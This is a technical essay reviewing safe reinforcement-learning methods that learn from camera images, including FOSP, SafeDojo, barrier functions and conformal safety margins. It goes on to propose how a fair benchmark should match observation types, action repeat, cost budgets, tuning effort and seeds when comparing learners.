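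| Task | FOSP reward, before and after online training | FOSP cost, before and after | SafeDreamer after the same two stages, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 19.2 / 0.02 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 12.7 / 0.3 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 10.7 / 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 10.3 / 0.12 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 9.8 / 0.09 |

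FOSP began online training with a cost below the usual budget of 25 on every task. If its cost on PointGoal1 never rose above the starting level of 1.4, the 500 online episodes added at most 700 units of cost, about 2% of LAMBDA's total. SafeDreamer also started with low costs after offline training, so much of this benefit comes from the recorded data itself.

But somebody has to produce that data. The DreamerV3 baseline in the same experiments had a cost of 85 per episode on PointGoal1. If the unsafe third of the dataset was similar, its 200 episodes contained about 17,000 units of cost. That excludes any cost from training the policies that recorded the data, which took 1.5 million steps per task. Offline training reduces harm if the records already exist or come from a simulator. If a real robot has to crash to create them, offline training mostly moves the harm to an earlier stage.

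Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. A person operated the arm to record 200 trajectories, 50 of which included a collision. The agent received camera images along with the pose of the arm's gripper. After offline training, the researchers changed the obstacles or the target and let the arm practise for about 40 trials. The share of tests with a collision was:

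| New task | Before practice | During practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Success rates rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. In places, the paper describes FOSP as learning without constraint violations, but these figures contradict that. The figures are imprecise because each entry is based on only 20 tests. For example, 4 collisions in 20 tests are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6% to 44%.

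A 40% collision rate over 40 trials means only about 16 collisions. That may be acceptable for an arm touching a block, but not for a car near pedestrians. FOSP's objective constrains future cost to zero, but a learned network estimates that cost, so the objective does not guarantee zero cost on the robot.

### Practising in generated video

*SafeDojo* avoids real collisions by getting all of its unsafe examples from simulation. It starts with a vision-language-action model trained on collision-free demonstrations and improves it in a world model that generates video. The world model is Wan 2.2, an existing video generator that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks. Exactly half of these trajectories contain a collision, so the safety data is much better balanced than the experience an agent collects as it becomes more careful.

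For each training situation, the policy proposes 16 trajectories, and the world model generates the resulting frames in chunks of eight steps. One network predicts from the frames whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of contact at each step from the latent state and the proposed actions. The algorithm reinforces trajectories whose reward is above the average of the 16 and penalises those whose cost is above average, with a Lagrange multiplier weighting the penalty.

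The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision isn't averaged out over a long, otherwise safe trajectory. If 10 of 200 steps have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest are near zero, the average over all steps is 0.045, below SafeDojo's limit of 0.2. The average of the highest 16 is 0.56, well above the limit.

The main simulated test placed obstacles near the target object. "Safe success" requires completing the task with no collision, and the last column averages the paper's results for the 16 individual tasks:

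| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeVLA, model-free with a cost constraint | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success, but most of its advantage over SafeVLA came from completing more tasks, as it collided only slightly less often. With obstacles in new places, its rate was 49.62%, compared with 49.50% for SafeVLA. The individual results suggest 50 test episodes per task, so the difference is one episode in 800.

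SafeDojo's results were more impressive on real arms, where it completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA safely completed 18. Adapting SafeDojo to the real arms required 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. Each task had only ten trials, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 safe completions.

The method works only if simulated contacts resemble real ones closely enough for the safety network to detect the danger. At the checkpoint the researchers selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well below the limit. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint. The average is also calculated from the model's predictions, so it leaves out any danger that the model consistently fails to predict.

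### Constraints on every state

LAMBDA and SafeDojo limit unsafe behavior only on average, which permits an occasional bad episode. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the agent out of unsafe states at every step. They adapted the barrier function from control theory, which assigns a positive number to safe states and a negative number to unsafe ones. If the number can never change from positive to negative, an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe.

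Classical barrier functions need a known model of the environment and a compact description of its state. Zhan and colleagues had only images, so they learned a latent world model, a network that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe, and a function $B$ over the latent states. If $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the expected next latent state, their condition on each step is

$$B(\bar z_{t+1})-B(z_t)+\alpha B(\bar z_{t+1})>0$$

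If $\alpha$ is a constant of 0.1, $B(\bar z_{t+1})$ must be greater than $B(z_t)/1.1$. From a value of 1, the function can fall only to about 0.91 in one step, so it can approach zero but not cross it. From an unsafe value of −1, it must rise to at least about −0.91, which steers the agent back towards safety. The policy and the function are trained together on imagined trajectories, with a penalty wherever they break the condition.

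Zhan and colleagues report that, on Safety Gym tasks, their method commits significantly fewer violations throughout training than existing methods, converges faster to safe behaviour and earns competitive reward. The number of violations throughout training is more relevant to harm in training than the final cost is. But they assume that a detector, perhaps combining several sensors, labels every unsafe state the agent enters, so the agent still learns from real violations.

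They also state that the method has no formal guarantee, because the agent can't observe the full state. The condition applies to the expected next state, which may be safe even if some possible next states are not. A hazard that the latent state leaves out can't affect $B$.

AEGIS, the safety filter in SafeDojo's comparison, uses a barrier function to check each action that an already trained policy proposes, and changes the action if it would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. AEGIS avoided collisions in more episodes than SafeDojo did, but completed half as many tasks. Its theoretical guarantee depends on accurate geometry and camera calibration, which the SafeDojo paper calls impractical in open-ended environments. Where that information is available and a collision is much worse than an unfinished task, a filter may be the better choice.

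### Margins with a statistical guarantee

*Pixels to Proofs*, the 2026 method that plans from raw pixels, adds safety margins for its world model's errors. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose such margins without assuming that the model is accurate. The designer measures the model's error in $n$ new situations, sorts the errors and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

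as the margin. The error in the next situation then stays within this margin with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 99 measurements and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 centimetres, the planner keeps the robot 12 centimetres further from every hazard than the model's predictions alone would require. A poor model gets a wide margin, and the robot may then find no way through.

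A 5% chance of error per decision still allows about 25 errors in an episode of 500 decisions. To cover a whole episode, the designer can record the largest error in each of 99 episodes and apply the same formula to those 99 errors.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same distribution as the measured ones. Reinforcement learning tends to break this assumption, because an improving policy takes the robot to places that earlier versions of the policy never reached. The designer could measure the errors again after each substantial change to the policy, but 99 episodes take 99,000 environment steps, about a tenth of LAMBDA's training run on PointGoal1.

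When a model learns from images, a designer who lacks the true positions of objects may have to measure prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next frame. If the encoder fails to represent a hazard, the hazard is missing from both states, and the measured error can be close to zero just before a collision. To set a margin on the robot's real distance from hazards, the designer therefore has to measure that distance independently, at least while calibrating the margin.

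## How a fair benchmark should control the type of observation

SafeDreamer's image and vector versions differ in more than the type of observation. Huang and colleagues list the settings in an appendix:

| Setting | Image version | Vector version | Version it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Front and rear camera views | Vector modified to make model learning easier | Each gets some help |
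| Cost budget | 2 | 0 | Images |
| Predicted cost | A network learns it | Calculated from the reconstructed vector | Vectors |
| Extra sequences that the actor proposes to the planner | None | 25, on top of the usual 500 | Vectors |

The original experiments with LAMBDA and Safe SLAC used a single first-person view. If each camera covers 90 degrees, adding a rear camera reduces the unseen area from 270 degrees to 180. A hazard that the robot has just passed stays in view for longer, so the agent has less to remember. The rear view may also help explain why SafeDreamer learned PointPush1. When the box fills the front view, the rear camera still shows landmarks that the agent can use to work out its position.

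The vector version also got help, since hazard coordinates, which change smoothly as the robot moves, may be easier for a world model to predict than a lidar reading that jumps from one sector to the next. *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, the library that supplied the model-free baselines, describes a separate environment class for model-based learners, with lidar switched off by default. Two agents described as learning from vectors may therefore receive quite different observations.

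The stricter budget and the calculated cost bias the vector version's results in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so nobody can correct for these biases afterwards.

Huang and colleagues compared their agent with others more carefully within each type of observation. They gave the model-free baselines four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two layers of 64, or about 100 times as many weights. They also set a budget of 2 for these baselines and included the cost rate among their metrics. They write that all the Safety-Gymnasium experiments used identical settings, so LAMBDA and Safe SLAC presumably also had a rear camera.

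The reruns of Safe SLAC are less convincing. Huang and colleagues doubled its action repeat to 4 because faster updates had helped LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, but they don't mention the same benefit for Safe SLAC. They also list a learning rate of 0.0002 for its Lagrange multiplier. Hogewind and colleagues give that value in their table of settings but give a default of 0.000002 in their text. If the value in the text is right and the reruns used the one in the table, the learning rate was 100 times too high.

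SafeDreamer's comparison table also lists no model-free method with image input. It marks CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as vector-only, but this limitation comes from their usual implementations. PPO-Lagrangian can learn from images with a convolutional encoder, as it did in HASARD and CRAX.

### Crossing observations with learners

The missing arm is easy to specify. A crossed design trains every learner with every type of observation on identical tasks and records how many environment steps each combination needs to reach the same reward within the same budget. Invented results for two learners might look like this:

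| Learner | Steps from vectors | Steps from images | Images divided by vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 2.0 million | 12 million | 6 |
| World model | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 2 |

Comparing LAMBDA with TRPO-Lagrangian is like comparing 0.8 million with 2.0 million, the two cells on a diagonal, which makes images look cheaper than vectors. The full table shows that images are more expensive for both learners, and that the world model reduces the extra expense by a factor of three:

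$$\frac{N_{\text{model, images}}/N_{\text{model, vector}}}{N_{\text{free, images}}/N_{\text{free, vector}}}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13$$

If learning from images requires a world model, this number should be close to zero, because the model-free agent would never learn from images in a reasonable number of steps. If a world model just improves learning in general, the number should be close to 1. To test the remaining view, the benchmark needs a third row, in which the same world-model agent also receives the true state during training.

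The learners should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the model-free row used DrQ-v2 with a memory and a Lagrange multiplier instead of PPO-Lagrangian, the difference between the rows would come mainly from learning to predict the environment.

Even the same learner can't use the same settings for images and state vectors. SafeDreamer gives its observation, reward and cost losses a weight of 1 each. If the observation loss is a sum over components, an image contributes 12,288 terms and a 60-number vector contributes 60, so the cost loss has far less relative influence with images. The benchmark therefore has to tune settings equally thoroughly for each combination of learner and observation type, and the best settings may differ.

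### From full state to image, one change at a time

A crossed table with two columns still can't show why images need more steps, because a camera changes the amount of information and its format at the same time. Intermediate observations can separate these effects:

| Observation | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| 1. Full state: exact positions and velocities of the robot, its joints and every object | |
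| 2. See-through lidar and body sensors | Merges objects in the same direction and drops distant ones |
| 3. Lidar that obstacles block, and body sensors | Hides objects behind other objects |
| 4. The same, limited to the camera's field of view | Hides objects beside and behind the robot |
| 5. Image and body sensors | Replaces lidar readings with pixels |
| 6. Image alone | Removes velocity and joint readings |

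Body sensors here are those that measure the robot's own motion and, if it has legs, its joint angles. Every agent should have a memory, because otherwise rows 3, 4 and 6 would also measure how badly an agent without one copes with missing information.

In PointPush1, LAMBDA learned the task once the box was transparent, so the largest drop should come between rows 2 and 3 of the table. In DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA learned to walk without joint angles, so removing them between rows 5 and 6 should not prevent the agent from learning the task or being safe, though it may need more steps.

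The step from row 4 to row 5 is the least controlled because it changes both the information and its format. An image adds the shapes of objects and can show two hazards in the same direction, but all of its information is harder to decode. For a stricter test, the simulator could draw the readings from row 4 as bars in a 64 by 64 image. If an agent learned more slowly from this image than from the list of numbers, the format alone would be the cause.

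### What current suites allow

Safety-Gymnasium already covers much of this range. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023) considered Safety Gym's visual input rudimentary because its scenes were made of basic geometric shapes, so they built a more realistic visual environment. It offers colour images with or without a depth reading for each pixel, and it renders twice as fast as Safety Gym on a CPU. According to the *Safe Vision* documentation page, all tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and vision groups support both vectors and images. Researchers switch to images by adding "Vision" to the task name.

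Row 3 may need more than the suite's "natural" lidar, which casts rays through the scene and can be switched on with a single setting. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* warns that this lidar makes tasks significantly more difficult, but also explains that each lidar detects only one class of object. If the rays for the goal ignore the box, they pass straight through it, and PointPush1 still has no hidden goal.

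Natural lidar also returns a distance, or −1 if it detects nothing, whereas pseudo-lidar scales its readings. Natural lidar's rays can miss an object. With 16 evenly spaced rays, neighbouring rays are about 78 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres, so a hazard 40 centimetres wide can fit between them. Horizontal rays would also pass over a circle painted on the floor.

A better design would keep pseudo-lidar but delete the reading for any object that another object blocks from view. The sectors, scale and range would then be the same in rows 2 and 3.

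CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, also supports both vectors and images, and its speed makes it the better choice for testing model-free agents. It can send different observations to the actor and the critic, so a researcher could add a model-free agent with a privileged critic without changing the simulator. HASARD has no vector version, so it can't be used for the vector half of the comparison.

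MetaDrive, a driving simulator, shows why row 5 should have its own label. Its image observation combines the camera image with the car's state and navigation data. Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer there, and after 4 million training steps the agent reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2. This is a good result for a camera combined with other sensors, but it isn't evidence about learning from images alone. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the agent was trained and tested on the same road.

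### Action repeat

In a run of 1 million steps with 1,000-step episodes, the action repeat has these effects:

| Action repeat | Decisions in the whole run | Decisions per episode | Environment steps in a 15-decision rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 500 | 30 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 250 | 60 |

Counting environment steps keeps the amount of experience comparable, but the action repeat also affects learning. With a horizon of 15, LAMBDA's imagined rollouts cover 30 environment steps in its original experiments, which use an action repeat of 2, and 60 in Huang and colleagues' rerun, which uses 4. The longer rollout can include a hazard that the shorter one would miss, but the robot reacts half as often. At Safety Gym's default of 0.02 seconds per environment step, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 8 centimetres between decisions with an action repeat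 of 4, which could matter when the budget is close to zero.

Changing the action repeat also changes the effect of the discount factor, which determines how much an agent values later rewards and costs. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 200 environment steps away keeps 37% of its value when the action repeat is 2, and 61% when it is 4. A designer who raises the action repeat from 2 to 4 would have to lower the factor to $0.99^2\approx0.98$ to keep the same weighting. Huang and colleagues left LAMBDA's factor at 0.99.

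A benchmark should therefore fix the action repeat for all cells and adjust the discount factor if it compares several action repeats. It should also fix how the simulator records cost during a held action. Hogewind and colleagues add up the cost of all the steps. If a simulator kept only the cost of the last of four steps, it would record no cost for three out of four hazard contacts that last one step.

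### Budget, cost and data

Every cell needs the same cost budget and the same definition of cost. In CRAX, the cost of a hazard region grows as the robot goes deeper into it, so a budget of 25 allows a different amount of contact than in Safety Gym.

Agents that observe images and agents that observe states should also learn about cost from the same source. The simplest rule is that every agent must learn cost from the steps on which it incurs one. A second set of runs could give every agent the exact cost function. The difference between the two sets would show how much of the difficulty of images comes from recognising hazards.

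A benchmark should count every environment step from the first, whichever policy takes it. Safe SLAC collects 60,000 steps with random actions before its policy starts to learn. These are only 6% of a run of 1 million steps, but they have a large effect on the measured sample efficiency of fast learners. Suppose that after this warm-up, an agent that observes state vectors needs another 40,000 steps and one that observes images needs another 140,000. The ratio of image steps to state steps is $200{,}000/100{,}000=2$ with the warm-up and $140{,}000/40{,}000=3.5$ without it.

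Recorded datasets count too, including the steps that trained the policies that recorded them, though a benchmark can list these steps separately.

The results should also include the number of gradient steps, or updates to the networks, because an agent can often use fewer environment steps by learning more from each one. LAMBDA makes 100 updates per episode, or 100,000 in a run of 1 million steps. SafeDreamer has a "train ratio" of 512, which in Dreamer agents normally means that training replays 512 stored steps for each new one. Each update uses 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 stored steps, so there is one update for every two new steps. The total should be reported directly, because a run of 1 million environment steps would have 125,000 updates if a "step" is a decision and 500,000 if it is an environment step.

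Computing time is useful to report alongside the number of environment steps, but it can't replace that number because it also depends on hardware. As and colleagues report that LAMBDA takes about 18 hours for a million steps, nearly five hours more than Hogewind and colleagues measured on different hardware.

### Equal tuning

Every cell should get the same number of tuning trials over equally wide ranges. In CRAX, changing only PPO's clip setting tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push, so a carefully tuned image agent could easily beat a poorly tuned vector agent.

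Unequal tuning also creates an advantage through luck. If a setting has no real effect and reward varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 trials will be about 3.5 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 5.6. Researchers can remove this part of the advantage by choosing settings on one group of random seeds and reporting results from another.

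The results should also include the steps used for tuning. If tuning takes 20 trials of 1 million steps each, it uses 20 times as much experience as a reported run of the same length. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot most of the damage would happen during tuning. The learning curve from the final run doesn't show the advantage of an agent that works with its default settings on every task.

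### Seeds, intervals and rare accidents

For each run, the main result should be the number of steps until the policy reaches a chosen reward while staying within the budget. The benchmark could require an average over five successive evaluations so that one or two lucky tests don't count. Some runs will never reach the target, which leaves the mean number of steps across all runs undefined. The benchmark can still report the median if more than half of the runs succeed, along with the share that failed.

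The number of seeds limits how precisely researchers can measure a ratio. If runs with the same settings typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 in the steps they need, a measured ratio of 2 between images and vectors has roughly these 95% intervals:

| Seeds per cell | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 to 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 2.8 |

With three seeds, as in the Safe SLAC experiments, the data would be consistent with agents needing no more steps to learn from images than from vectors. Both As et al. and Huang et al. used five seeds, which would be enough to detect a difference but not to measure it well. Tomilin et al. tested different numbers of seeds in CRAX and chose ten, because the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Ten is also a sensible minimum for estimating a ratio.

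Measuring safety requires many test episodes as well as many seeds. Both As et al. and Huang et al. test a policy on 10 episodes at a time, while CRAX uses 128. A policy that has a cost of 60 in 5% of its episodes and 0 in the others has an average cost of 3, which is over SafeDreamer's budget of 2. There is a 60% chance that all 10 test episodes will have zero cost, making the policy appear perfectly safe. With 128 episodes, that chance is about 0.1%.

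Averages over tasks can also hide accidents. Huang and colleagues report the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the scores before averaging. With five runs on each of five tasks, the interquartile mean drops the six highest of the 25 scores, so it could leave out every run of a task on which the agent was badly unsafe. The interquartile mean works well for reward, because one lucky run can't dominate it. For cost, a benchmark should report the ordinary mean, the worst task and the share of runs that finished over budget.

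A fair benchmark should also report the total cost each run accumulates by the time it reaches the target reward, including collisions during the warm-up.

### Does equal information make cameras unrealistic?

One might object that these controls remove the reason for studying cameras. Ji and colleagues attribute the interest in learning from vision alone mainly to its use in the real world, and Tomilin and colleagues argue in HASARD that vision makes safe reinforcement learning more realistic and widely applicable. Real cameras have blind spots and obstacles block their view, so a benchmark that makes boxes transparent or limits lidar to a camera's field of view would test robots that nobody would build.

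The objection is right that such a benchmark can't reliably predict which sensor will work better in practice. A company choosing between a camera and a lidar unit for a warehouse robot wants to know how each performs with its own strengths and weaknesses. If lidar works better because it covers the full 360 degrees around the robot, that is a good reason to buy it, and a test that removed this advantage would mislead the company.

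But the company can't learn what to improve from a natural comparison. If the camera-based robot learns slowly because it can't detect what is behind it, a second camera may solve the problem, and a better vision network won't. If it learns slowly because its information comes as images, a second camera adds more pixels to decode and may slow learning further. Only a comparison under matched conditions can distinguish these cases.

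The usual comparison in Safety Gym is neither matched nor natural, because the vector agent has the advantage of lidar that detects objects through other objects, which it would not have outside the simulator. The documentation says the lidar observations are closer to what real robots have because they are local and contain no global information. This is a fair argument for using lidar instead of a list of every object's coordinates, but it doesn't justify lidar that detects a goal through a box.

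A benchmark with graded observations allows both natural and matched comparisons. Rows 3 and 5 give a natural comparison between a robot with lidar and one with a camera, and comparisons between neighbouring rows are close to matched. Papers would only have to state which comparison supports which claim.

The full design has six observations, two learners, five tasks and ten seeds, which makes 600 runs, half of them with a world model. At Safe SLAC's speed of about 10 hours per million steps, 300 world-model runs of 2 million steps would take about 256 days on one machine, not counting tuning. A laboratory with less computing time could start with rows 3 and 5 on PointGoal1 and PointPush1. That takes 80 runs, and the 40 with a world model would take a little over four days on eight machines.
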